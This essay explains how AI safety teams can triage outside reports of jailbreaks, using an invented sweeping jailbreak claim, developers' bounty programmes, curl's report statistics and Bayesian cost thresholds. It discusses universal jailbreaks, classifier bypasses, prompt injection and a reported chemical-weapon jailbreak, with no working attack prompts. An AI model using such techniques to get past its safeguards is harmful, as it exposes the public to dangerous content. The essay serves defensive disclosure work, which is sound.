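# How AI safety teams should triage extraordinary vulnerability claims from outside researchers

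## What a safety team receives and what it has to decide

Companies that build large AI models train them to refuse some requests, such as help with making a weapon or writing malicious software. They add further safeguards around the model, including classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and block dangerous ones. People outside these companies look for ways past the safeguards. Some of them, called reporters here, send the company a report when they think they have found one. The safety team then triages these reports, which means quickly sorting them to decide which deserve a specialist's time.

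The message below is an invented example, though a typical one.

> URGENT: total collapse of AI alignment. I have discovered a recursive semantic resonance that dissolves the ethical layer of every language model in existence. No safeguard survives it. I have confirmed this on all major systems. The method is too dangerous to put in writing. I require a call with your head of safety within 24 hours.

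The reporter in this invented example claims to have a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards should block. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines universal jailbreaks in its help page *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* as techniques that "consistently bypass safety measures across multiple harmful queries". Anthropic used a stricter test when it invited outsiders to attack a prototype set of classifiers. According to its paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, the testers received ten forbidden queries, and a jailbreak counted as universal only if the model gave a detailed answer to all ten. Both definitions cover many requests put to one developer's system. The reporter claims much more, that one technique defeats every system from every company, but sends no prompt, transcript or model name. The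 report therefore lacks a proof of concept, a working demonstration that lets the recipient see the claimed effect.

### Improbable claims, severe claims and two ways to be wrong

People call a claim like this extraordinary either because it is improbable given what is already known or because it would be very serious if true. The invented report is both, which makes the two easy to confuse, but many claims are only one or the other. The claim that a certain emoji makes every model from every company swear, for example, is improbable but would matter little if true. A report that one named model gives usable steps for a chemical weapon is serious, and not especially improbable. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four leading models by combining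 simple public techniques.

The more improbable a report is, the more evidence a team should want before believing it. Severity matters for a different reason, which is that it determines how much harm a mistake would do. A team that treats severity as a reason for doubt will reject the reports it most needs, while one that prioritizes reports by how alarming they sound lets the most alarmist writers decide how it spends its time.

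A safety team can make two kinds of mistake. It makes a false dismissal when it rejects or neglects a report of a real vulnerability. It makes a wasted check when it spends skilled time on a report that turns out to describe nothing that needs fixing. Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the AI safety training programme MATS, describes what looks like a false dismissal. In October 2025 he emailed the developer SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is only his account, and SpaceXAI may have acted without telling him, but a person who reports a vulnerability has no way to know that.

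During its 2026 dispute with the US government over access to its model Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that the potential jailbreaks disclosed to it were benign responses or minor findings. Anthropic had an interest in rating them as minor. Even if its assessment was right, someone had to read each disclosure to determine that.

The two possible errors affect different people. If the team checks a false claim, it loses hours that it can count. Wrongly dismissing a real one has no immediate effect on the team, but if an attacker later finds the same technique, the attacker may harm people who have never heard of the report.

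The team can reject the report, ask for more evidence, check the claim or escalate it. Rejecting the report takes a minute and ends the matter unless somebody reopens it. Asking for more evidence also takes little effort, and it passes the work back to the person who says the evidence exists. To check the claim, someone with the right skills has to try to produce the effect and judge the result. For a claim about biological weapons, that person needs to know biology as well as prompting. Escalating means taking the report straight to people who can change the safeguards, restrict the model or warn other developers, possibly before anyone has finished checking. The invented report gives the team nothing to run, so a check is impossible for now and the practical choice is between rejecting it and asking for more, despite the demand for a call within 24 hours.

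### How an attack on a model differs from a software bug

Software companies have sorted vulnerability reports from outsiders for decades, and AI developers have adopted many of their methods, including the bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports. These methods best suit a bug that is located in a specific piece of code, appears every time the same input is given, produces a plainly wrong result (such as showing a user a stranger's data), and can be removed with a patch.

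Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt on one run and comply with it on the next. If a technique works a quarter of the time, an employee who tests it once has a 75% chance of seeing it fail. OpenAI (2026) allows for this in its Safety Bug Bounty, where certain attacks on AI agents qualify if they reproduce at least half the time.

The system may also have changed since the researcher tested it. Anthropic, in its account of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, warns that the classifiers "might change over time" as the company learns from feedback and real use. A report that the safety team can't reproduce may have been accurate a few days earlier. With installed software, the version number usually shows whether the team is testing what the researcher tested, but a developer can adjust the classifiers around a hosted model without changing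 the model's name.

The team then has to decide whether the output is harmful, which is often hard in cybersecurity. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four classes: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk "dual use" work, low-risk "dual use" work, and benign tasks such as debugging. For the high-risk class, which includes penetration testing and writing exploits, Anthropic says the difference between legitimate and harmful work lies in who is doing it and under what authorisation, but a transcript may not show either.

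Anthropic also has its classifiers block some harmless requests, as a "safety margin" that makes them more likely to catch harmful ones. A reporter who gets one of these harmless requests through has bypassed a safeguard, but only to get an answer that Anthropic would have preferred to allow. The report is true but may not require a fix. Other "jailbreaks" do not count at all. Anthropic does not object to techniques that make Claude reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, because it publishes those instructions itself. OpenAI likewise excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine.

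Repairs tend to be partial. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks the technique behind the Fable 5 dispute "in over 99% of cases". If 1% of attempts still succeed and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, the failures may cluster on particular prompts, and monitoring may catch the attacker long before the hundredth try, but the team cannot mark the report as fixed and forget it.

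Google makes this distinction in its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, where a security vulnerability is a loophole that requires a fix, while abuse risks are "often inherent to product features" and call for protections against exploitation at scale. Google has also argued that jailbreak fixes need long-term work across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The two positions are partly compatible, since a classifier that learns from a few examples can quickly block most of a class and still let some attempts through.

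### Where the reports arrive

The reports a safety team receives depend a good deal on what the company has said it wants. Piao, Li and Woods studied the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025, revised January 2026). They found no public reporting channel at 96 of the companies (36%). Another 40% ran bug bounties, 16% had a formal policy for accepting reports without paying for them, and the remaining 21 companies offered little more than a contact address. Only 48 of the 264 companies (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

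Where policies did mention them, companies were most welcoming to flaws that resemble ordinary security problems. Piao and colleagues counted how often the policies placed each type in or out of scope:

| Type of flaw | Mentions | In scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 9 |
| Prompt injection (an attacker's text takes over a model working for someone else) | 14 | 10 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 |
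| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 |
| Hallucination (the model states falsehoods as fact) | 7 | 1 |

The counts are small, so if one more company accepted jailbreaks, the share that do would rise from 27% to 36%. The researchers could not see private programmes, where developers do much of their paid jailbreak testing.

The companies' reasons for excluding AI flaws match quite closely the ways those flaws differ from software bugs. Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five pointed to poor reproducibility, and two said they could not patch the problem. Google also said that jailbreaks affect only the user's own session. This argument is sound in traditional security, where the victim is normally another account holder, and it also holds when a user gets a model to swear at them. It is much weaker when a jailbreak gets a model to help with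 weapons, because the people at risk are not in the session.

The survey covers policy changes only up to August 2025, and the largest developers have since changed their reporting channels. OpenAI opened its public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. The programme covers hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around account restrictions. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI may pay, case by case, for other flaws that create a direct path to user harm and have a discrete fix.

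OpenAI runs a separate, private bounty programme for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon. In July 2026 it made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats a predefined biosafety challenge (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants state their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. After 27 July the programme covered only GPT-5.6, and OpenAI said it would tell participants about later changes of scope. The new maximum reward for exceptional critical findings in OpenAI's bug bounty is more than three times the biology reward, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

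Anthropic has more channels, and they overlap. Its public bug bounty covers infrastructure and code. In the May 2026 version of the bounty policy, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks and asks people to email them instead, with enough detail to replicate the issue. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) similarly excludes adversarial testing of models but welcomes jailbreak reports at a different address. In the same policy, Anthropic asks anyone whose finding affects several companies to report it to each one separately. The invented reporter, whose claim covers every existing model, would therefore have to file many reports.

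Anthropic runs a closed programme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, it offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of a system it had not yet released. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that researchers must be accepted into the programme, sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even resolved jailbreaks, and let Anthropic grade their work against a rubric they cannot see.

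Cyber jailbreaks get nearly the opposite treatment. Anthropic has opened a programme for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. Anthropic does not pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the contrast to government pressure over Fable 5. The subject matter may also explain part of it, since discussing cyber flaws openly helps defenders in a way that discussing routes to a biological weapon does not.

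Anthropic's help page links to a form where any member of the public can submit a universal jailbreak that elicits information about biological threats, though the company promises neither payment nor a reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the problem, in Anthropic's case, when they argue that a researcher outside the closed programmes has nowhere safe to take a weapons-related jailbreak.

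Other large developers exclude jailbreaks from their bug bounties. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists Google as accepting prompt attacks, extraction of training data and model theft but not jailbreaks, and Meta as accepting only privacy and security issues. A year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that both still excluded jailbreaks, as did SpaceXAI, which refers problems with its models to an email address. They also tried the reporting tools inside Google's product. They received no acknowledgement when they used the thumbs-down button and its label for unsafe content, and neither the button nor the legal complaint form let them describe a method rather than a particular answer.

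None of the paid programmes would take the invented report. It names no model and lacks the proof of concept that a bug bounty requires, and its author would have to apply and be accepted before entering a closed programme. The report will go to a general safety address, which can receive almost anything, including a careful report from a researcher whom a closed programme turned away or who refused to sign the agreement.

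## How often reported vulnerabilities turn out to be real

Before anyone studies a report's wording, the safety team can check what share of similar past reports described a real vulnerability. This share, called the base rate, cannot settle any single case, but it gives the team a starting point for weighing the reporter's evidence.

### Combining a base rate with evidence

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, lets the team work out how far a piece of evidence should move it from that starting point. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A base rate of 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19, meaning one real report for every nineteen unfounded ones. The rule is:

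*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a piece of evidence appears in real reports than in unfounded ones. Suppose 60% of real jailbreak reports include a full transcript from a named model, and 15% of unfounded ones do. Such a transcript would then have a likelihood ratio of 4.

With a base rate of 5%, a transcript that quadruples the odds that a report is real raises the probability to about 17%. With a base rate of 15%, the same transcript raises it to about 41%. A team that starts from the lower base rate would therefore be fairly sure that the report is unfounded, while a team that starts from the higher one would be close to undecided.

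A missing transcript makes a report less likely to be real. On the same figures, 40% of real reports and 85% of unfounded ones lack a transcript, a ratio of about 0.47, so not having one lowers a 5% probability to about 2.4%. The invented report has no transcript, which counts against it, though less than its tone might suggest.

### What "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" means

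People who doubt a vulnerability report often quote the maxim "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized it in his 1979 book *Broca's Brain*. *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, a post on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, also credits Sagan with its first known appearance in print, in December 1977. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi said he had coined it from remarks by David Hume and Pierre-Simon Laplace.

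In *Of Miracles* (1748), Hume argued that a listener should weigh the improbability of a miracle against the improbability that the witness is lying or mistaken, and believe in the miracle only if the falsehood of the testimony "would be more miraculous" than the event. In odds form, the likelihood ratio of the evidence must exceed the odds against the claim. If one claim in 10,000 of a given type is true, the evidence needs a ratio above 9,999 before the claim is more likely true than false.

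In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, the French mathematician Laplace considers a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten. If a ball is drawn from an urn of a thousand numbered balls and the witness reports number 79, Laplace calculates that the witness is 90% likely to be right, even though the chance of drawing that ball was one in a thousand. If the urn instead holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the witness reports white, the chance of drawing white is also one in a thousand, but the witness is less than 1% likely to be right.

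The two cases differ in how many wrong answers a false witness can give. When another number is drawn, a false witness can name any of 999 wrong numbers and will rarely pick 79, so the testimony has a likelihood ratio of 8,991. When a black ball is drawn, a false witness can only say "white", so the ratio is 9. A vulnerability report resembles the testimony about number 79 if it quotes a long, specific and correct answer that the model should have withheld and that the reporter could hardly have written unaided. "Every model is broken" is more like the testimony about the white ball, since anyone who wants to make the largest possible claim will make that one.

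Laplace also considered a witness with something to gain. If the witness has bet on number 79, and so names it in one of every nine lies, the probability that 79 was really drawn drops from 90% to 7.5%. Bug bounties and the prospect of fame give reporters a similar interest.

Agreement between witnesses can be very strong evidence. Laplace imagines two witnesses, one who tells the truth nine times in ten and another who does so seven times in ten, who both name the same ball as the one drawn from a hundred. If they have not colluded, the odds that they are right are 2,079 to 1. Two reporters who send in the same attack may have copied it from the same forum or asked the same AI model to find it, in which case the second report adds little to the first.

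Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, argues that because Sagan never defined "extraordinary", people misuse the maxim by applying it to whatever offends majority opinion. One of his examples is the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid impact caused a sudden cooling about 12,900 years ago, which two critics called extraordinary despite what Deming considers significant physical evidence. He would reserve the word for claims directly contradicted by a mass of observations made under identical conditions. Under this definition, earlier failures don't count against a new trial if the experimenter changes even one parameter.

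Deming is right that calling a claim extraordinary is not an argument, but his requirement of identical conditions goes too far. Every new jailbreak changes at least one parameter, so under this requirement no number of failed attacks could justify scepticism about the next one. The requirement is also stricter than Hume's view. Hume mentions an Indian prince who refused to believe in frost. The prince had never been anywhere cold, so nothing in his experience contradicted frost, but Hume still thinks he "reasoned justly" in asking for very strong testimony. The prince was wrong, though, and a safety team that has only seen old attacks on old models may be in his position.

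Deming reads Hume as saying that extraordinary evidence is just a very large number of observations, so a million and one sightings would outweigh a million contrary ones. Laplace's example of the numbered ball shows why counting observations is not enough, because a single report can have a likelihood ratio in the thousands. If an employee runs a prompt and the model gives detailed instructions it should have refused to give, the team does not need more such responses than earlier refusals to conclude that the vulnerability is real.

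In odds form, the maxim means that a claim with lower starting odds needs evidence with a higher likelihood ratio to reach the same probability. It does not require a special type of evidence, allow a team to ignore the evidence it has, or justify doubting a claim merely because it is severe. Anyone who invokes it should be able to explain why the starting odds are low. Pigliucci and Boudry similarly object that believers and sceptics often use the burden of proof as a rhetorical move against each other. They would rather treat it as a question for Bayesian decision theory, which combines probabilities with the consequences of each mistake.

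### How curl's rate collapsed and recovered

The most useful public data on how often reported vulnerabilities are real comes from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes the outcomes of the security reports the project receives. In the years before 2025, more than 15% of those reports described a confirmed vulnerability.

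According to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), about 5% of the vulnerability reports the curl project had received in 2025 by early July were real. Reports were arriving at about two a week, and roughly a fifth were "AI slop", machine-written text about flaws that often did not exist. The rate for the whole year ended below 5%. Because volume had more than doubled, the number of real reports fell by much less than the rate did, and most of the drop in the rate came from additional bad reports.

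In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg announced that curl's bounty, begun in April 2019, would stop on 31 January 2026, as one of several attempts to deter bad reports. The project also moved from HackerOne to GitHub, decided that this was a mistake, and returned to HackerOne on 1 March without restoring the rewards (Stenberg, *curl security moves again*, 2026).

Reports were much better after the return. By 22 April, the confirmed share was back to 15–16%, at about twice the 2025 volume (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). Twice as many reports at three times the confirmation rate means roughly six times as many real vulnerabilities. Almost all of these reports involved AI, as the earlier slop had.

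| Period | Volume of reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Less than half the 2025 rate | Above 15% |
| 2025 | About two a week by July | Under 5% |
| April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| November 2026 (one batch from an AI scanner) | 45 at once | 11% |

Better tools probably explain more of the improvement in curl's vulnerability reports than the end of its bounty does. When a reader asked what curl had done to improve the quality, Stenberg (2026) replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In fact, curl had stopped paying for reports a few weeks earlier, which may have discouraged people who sent in anything that might earn money. But maintainers of more than twenty other projects told Stenberg in a poll that they saw the same trend, and curl's bounty cannot explain a change at Firefox or the Linux kernel. He calls the poll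 unscientific, and maintainers who had noticed a change were presumably more likely to answer.

The number of reports kept rising. In May curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*. The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports in July so that they could rest, which leaves a gap in the data.

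The latest detailed figures come from OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic uses AI to search open-source code for flaws. In November it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, or 11.1%, which was below their average for 2026. Another 36 were ordinary bugs with no real security consequence, and three were not bugs at all. The fix proposed in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability it described.

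Depending on what counts as real, the rate for this batch was 11% or 91%. The higher figure counts the 41 of 45 findings that identified some kind of problem. curl had also raised its standard for the lowest severity level, so some findings it rejected in November might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 18 April 2026 that on one Friday in April he confirmed a vulnerability, then changed his mind and called it just a bug. An AI developer has to make a similar judgment when a reporter bypasses a safeguard but obtains nothing harmful.

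A base rate can become outdated within months. A team still using curl's 2025 figure in April 2026 would have given a report with moderately good evidence a 17% chance of being real when it should have given 41%. Even Stenberg, who sees every report, underestimated the change. In April he thought curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, but by November it had confirmed 81, as many as the bounty had found from 2019 to the middle of 2025.

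Using only recent reports would help, but there may be too few of them to give a reliable rate. In his weekly email of 11 April 2026, Stenberg mentions seven new reports, one of which proved accurate. That is 14%, close to the longer-run figure, but one more accurate report would have doubled the rate and one fewer would have made it zero. For a project of curl's size, a few months of reports is a reasonable compromise. A team should shorten the period when it has reason to think reporters have changed their tools.

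Serious vulnerabilities have a much lower base rate. In May 2026 Stenberg reported that every vulnerability found in curl over the previous few years had been low or medium severity, and that the last high-severity one dated from October 2023. Then in October the project released a fix for another high-severity vulnerability, and moved the release forward by a few weeks because of it, as Stenberg (2026) recounts in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*. A maintainer who had concluded from three years without a high-severity vulnerability that reports of serious flaws were always wrong would have dismissed that one.

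### Which reports are comparable

The invented report can be grouped with security reports, jailbreak reports, claims to defeat every model, or messages without a proof of concept. Each group has a different base rate, and Bayes' rule does not determine which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Reports in a narrower group resemble this one more closely, but there are fewer of them from which to calculate a rate.

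curl's 15% is a poor guide to jailbreaks. Anyone can read curl's source code, run the program at home and send the maintainers a test that triggers the flaw. Someone who attacks a hosted model cannot see inside it or keep a fixed copy to test.

Rates vary even within curl. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on the code in June 2026 and found 22 issues, one of which had been confirmed as a vulnerability by 12 June, according to Stenberg's weekly email of that date. That is about 5%, compared with 15–16% for ordinary reports that spring. One likely reason is that the engineer listed everything worth a look, while most reporters pick out a single finding they believe in.

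Changes to the reporting channel also change which reports are counted. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to file low- and medium-severity reports in public and to use the private channel only for serious ones. A confirmed rate for the private channel would now cover a very different set of reports from the one Stenberg counted in April.

An AI developer can work out what share of its own jailbreak reports turned out to be real, but it should do so separately for each channel. The report in the invented example came through a general safety address, so the rate from a closed programme with vetted applicants would overstate the chance that it is real.

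Nobody has published a base rate for claims to defeat every model, but a team can set an upper limit on the probability that such a claim is true. A technique that defeats every model must defeat the best-defended one, so the broad claim can't be more probable than the claim about that model alone. If a team thinks there is a 10% chance that a reporter has broken the team's own model, the chance that the reporter has broken every model is at most 10%. How far below 10% it is depends on how similar the models are. Companies train on much of the same text and use related methods, so a weakness in one model makes a weakness in another more likely.

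A team can also estimate the odds from its own records using Laplace's rule of succession, which applies when someone knows only how often a thing has happened so far. If *n* earlier claims have all failed, the chance that the next one is true is 1 / (*n* + 2). That is about 4.5% after 20 failures and about 0.5% after 200. Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise and pointed out that someone who understands why the sun rises should be far more confident than the formula allows. A safety team also knows more than its own tally, including that companies protect their models in different ways, so the true chance is probably lower than the rule gives. Still, 20 failed claims don't justify treating the next one as impossible.

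Public cases cannot show how often reported vulnerabilities are real, because people choose which ones to publish. Curl's security advisories cover only real vulnerabilities, while Stenberg's published list of 21 slop reports contains none. This selection is harder to correct for with AI models. Researchers publicise jailbreaks that worked and complain about companies that ignored them. Non-disclosure agreements keep other confirmed findings private, and hardly anyone writes about a bad report that a company rightly rejected. The public record could therefore make reports look either more or less reliable than they are.

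### Strange methods and sweeping claims

Some people argue that a safety team should not count a report's strangeness against it, because attacks on language models often look strange. In 2023, for example, researchers found that an absurd-looking request made ChatGPT reveal some of its training data. A triager who judged that report by how sensible it sounded would have wrongly dismissed it.

Laplace's definition of "extraordinary" supports the argument. He says that drawing number 475813 from an urn of a million numbers is an ordinary event, however unlikely that particular number was, because some number had to come out. Similarly, nobody could have predicted the 2023 request, but it was much less surprising that some odd request would make a model misbehave.

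A weakness of the argument is that people remember the 2023 case because it worked, while nobody recorded the absurd prompts that did nothing. How much strangeness should count against a report depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how common strangeness is among real and unfounded reports. Suppose that a report has a 15% chance of being real before its strangeness is considered, and that 80% of unfounded reports describe something absurd. If 60% of real reports do too, strangeness lowers the probability only to about 12%. If only 10% of real reports do, it lowers the probability to about 2%. No one has measured these shares. The argument is plausible for language models, where many real attacks are odd, but a single famous example cannot show how odd the typical one is.

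A real flaw that appears only under unusual conditions may matter less in curl than in a language model. Stenberg complains that AI tools now find flaws that appear only when a program combines curl's options in ways that no real program would. He treats many of these as ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities, because the programmer chooses the options and an attacker usually cannot. With a chatbot, the attacker writes the prompt, so it hardly matters that no normal user would type it.

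The invented report's sweeping claims are a much better reason to doubt it than its strangeness. "Recursive semantic resonance" may work despite its silly name. But the reporter says it works on every language model in existence and defeats every safeguard, and known successes have been much narrower. The universal jailbreaks that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite worked on two of four leading models, and a new classifier stops nearly all attempts at the technique behind the Fable 5 dispute.

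Reporters also tend to overstate severity. Stenberg writes that it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem in curl. His team could quickly rate more than 90% of recent years' submissions below high severity. Those figures are about software bugs, but people who report jailbreaks have the same reasons to exaggerate.

Laplace shows how exaggeration weakens testimony in his reply to Pascal. Pascal had argued that a promise of infinite happiness is worth acting on however doubtful its source. Laplace compares the promise to the report of a witness who says that the highest number was drawn from an urn and who would profit from being believed. Suppose the witness is truthful nine times in ten and names the highest number in half of all false reports. If the urn holds a thousand numbers, the report is less than 2% likely to be true. If it holds a million, the chance is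 about 2 in 100,000. A witness's report is therefore less credible when the claim is more impressive, provided that a witness making a false report would tend to choose the same claim.

This applies to the reporter's word, and only to the part of the message that makes the sweeping claim. Someone who has found a real jailbreak in one model may sincerely believe it works on all models after trying it on only two. The team should therefore estimate two probabilities for the hypothetical report. The chance that it describes a way to defeat every model is tiny, but the chance that the reporter has broken at least one model is closer to the base rate for jailbreak reports that arrive without proof.

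## How likely a claim must be before it is worth checking

A report that is probably unfounded can still be worth checking, because a check takes a few hours and dismissing a real vulnerability may do far more harm than losing that time. A team can work out the lowest probability at which a check is still worthwhile.

### The threshold

The calculation needs four quantities: *p*, the probability that the claim is real; *s*, the probability that the check would detect a real vulnerability; *L*, the loss the team avoids by learning of the vulnerability now; and *c*, the effort the check takes. *L* and *c* must be in the same unit, such as hours of skilled time.

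If the team dismisses the report, its expected loss is *p × L*. If it checks, it spends *c* whatever happens, and it still suffers the loss when the vulnerability is real and the check misses it. Its expected loss is then *c + p × (1 − s) × L*, which is the smaller of the two when

*p × s × L > c*

Dividing both sides by *s × L* gives the lowest probability worth checking. Suppose a check takes 2 hours and detects 80% of real vulnerabilities, and that missing one would do harm equivalent to 400 hours of work. The threshold is 2 / (0.8 × 400), which is 0.625%, or one report in 160. Even in mid-2025, a bad year, the confirmation rate Stenberg gave for curl was 5%, eight times this threshold.

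*L* is the hardest of the four to estimate, and the threshold depends heavily on it. With the same two-hour check, it varies as follows:

| Loss avoided (hours) | Lowest probability worth checking |
|---|---|
| 2 | 125% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 40 | 6.25% |
| 400 | 0.625% |
| 4,000 | 0.0625% |

A threshold above 100% means the check isn't worth doing even if the claim is certainly true. The claim that an emoji makes every model swear probably belongs in that row.

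The team also has to multiply each loss by the probability of that loss. Someone reading an alarming message like the invented report can easily multiply the loss from a collapse of every safeguard by the much higher probability that the reporter has broken one model.

It is easy to underestimate how much time a check takes. *On AI Slop vs OSS Security*, by a former triager for HackerOne, describes three people who spend a combined 4.5 hours on one false report. If a check takes that long, the threshold in the example rises from 0.625% to 1.4%. According to *Respecting maintainer time should be in security policies*, the length of AI-assisted reports also adds to the time maintainers need to reach a decision, whether or not the vulnerability is genuine.

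With language models, *s* depends on how many times the team runs the prompt. Suppose a technique works 25% of the time, setting up the test takes 90 minutes, and each run takes six minutes. With one run, the threshold is 1.6%. Six runs detect the technique 82% of the time and lower the threshold to 0.64%. Twenty runs raise it to 0.88%, because the later runs take time but barely raise the chance of detection.

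The invented report has no prompt to run, so *s* is close to zero and a check would be worth almost nothing, however large *p* and *L* are. A team can therefore decline to investigate without deciding that the reporter is wrong.

### What a false dismissal costs

Casey Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, argues that a false dismissal does far more harm than a wasted check. He helped build the triage queues at Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform. He estimates that a wasted check takes an hour, whereas a team that wrongly dismisses a report loses both the bug and the goodwill of the researcher, who learns that the queue is not worth the effort. The next person to find the same flaw may not report it.

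Dismissing a real finding may also drive the researcher away, and this loss is easy to leave out of *L* because the team never sees the reports that person would have sent. Suppose a reporter would have sent one more real finding in later years, worth another 400 hours, and has a 25% chance of giving up on reporting after a dismissal. That adds 100 hours to *L* and lowers the threshold from 0.625% to 0.5%.

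*Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) gives reasons to think *L* has fallen. Filippo Valsorda used to lead the Go programming language's security team. He told new members that they could ignore any other feedback but owed a response to vulnerability reports, because outsiders were offering scarce insight and keeping it confidential until a fix was ready. He now thinks language models are as good as almost any security researcher, and maintainers can run them too. If a team would soon have found the flaw itself, the report prevents only the harm that would have happened in the meantime.

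William Woodruff, whose comment Valsorda quotes, triages well over a dozen reports a week. He says a maintainer can now ban someone who sends slop and wait for a better report of the same vulnerability. That is close to the opposite of Ellis's view that the next person to have a dismissed flaw may be an attacker.

They disagree about who will find the flaw next. Attackers can run the same models as maintainers, which makes dismissing a report more harmful, although the maintainers' own searches make it less so. Valsorda expects attackers to struggle as much as defenders to tell real flaws from false ones. That is plausible for software bugs but less reassuring for jailbreaks, because an attacker who wants a forbidden answer can try a prompt and read the reply. Judging whether a technical answer is correct may still take expertise.

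Valsorda also accepts that reports of extremely severe vulnerabilities and reports from highly trusted sources remain special. He suggests that security teams may next have to get good at quickly identifying which reports are special. For an AI developer, a claimed jailbreak that helps with biological weapons would be special, since *L* is large even if the developer has a fair chance of finding the technique itself.

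### When the queue is full

The threshold of 0.625% applies only if the team can always find another two hours. If it can't, checking one report means leaving another unchecked, and the check is worthwhile only if it is worth more than checking the other report would be.

Suppose thirty reports arrive in a week, each takes two hours to check, and the team has 20 hours. Ten reports have a 15% chance of being real and the other twenty have a 2.5% chance, with *s* and *L* as before. Checking one of the stronger reports avoids an expected loss of 0.15 × 0.8 × 400 = 48 hours, and checking one of the weaker ones avoids 8. All thirty are therefore worth checking, but the ten stronger reports take up all 20 hours.

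A further report would need to be worth more than 48 hours to get a check that week. With the same *L*, its probability of being real would have to exceed 15%, 24 times the original threshold. A report with a 2.5% chance of being real would still go to the front if the team put its *L* at 4,000 hours, because it would be worth 80 hours. Severity should move a report up the queue, but the team has to estimate it itself because reporters often inflate it.

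When some checks take longer than others, the team should compare value per hour of checking. A report worth 48 hours that takes two hours to check yields 24 hours of value per hour. If an automated test can check one of the weaker reports, worth 8 hours, in 15 minutes with the same chance of detection, that check yields 32 hours of value per hour and should go first.

The twenty weaker reports contain half a real vulnerability on average, so the team misses about one every two weeks. It can hold them over, but if the following weeks are just as busy, it will never check them, which has the same outcome as rejecting them. More staff would help in this example, because the next two hours of skilled work would avoid eight hours of loss. Ellis warns against assuming that extra people will fix triage, because the judgments are hard to get right. On these figures, a new employee who misses half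 of real vulnerabilities would still be worth hiring, though there may be nobody suitable to hire for a claim about biological weapons.

Ellis says that he and his colleagues at Bugcrowd, like people at many other companies, designed their queues without allowing for any of this. Their aim was never to dismiss a real vulnerability by mistake, so they gave every plausible report the benefit of the doubt and had a skilled person try to disprove it. Obvious junk took little time to close, so the system worked as long as few reports were both plausible and wrong.

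With AI, writing and sending a report then took almost no effort, so reporters had less reason to care whether their reports were valid. AI also helped people find more real vulnerabilities. Ellis loosely estimates that good and bad reports have both increased tenfold. If a team once received 100 plausible reports a month, 20 of them wrong, and needed about an hour to disprove each wrong one, it spent about 20 hours a month on them. After a tenfold increase, it spends about 200 hours, more than one full-time employee can work in a month, even though the share of bad reports hasn't changed.

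Ellis still thinks the principle is right and blames what the industry built around it. The displacement argument is a reason to change the principle too. Once the queue is full, each hour spent disproving a plausible report is taken from the reports behind it, some of which are real. A rule against ever dismissing a real report therefore causes other real reports to be dismissed, and the order of arrival determines which ones.

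The largest public example is Microsoft's report queue, which Joe Miller described in a talk cited by Ellis. Submissions had risen tenfold to around 10,000 a month, and an engineer needed at least an hour to confirm that a reported issue did not exist. The share of reports with "nothing to fix" peaked at 42% and has since fallen to 24%.

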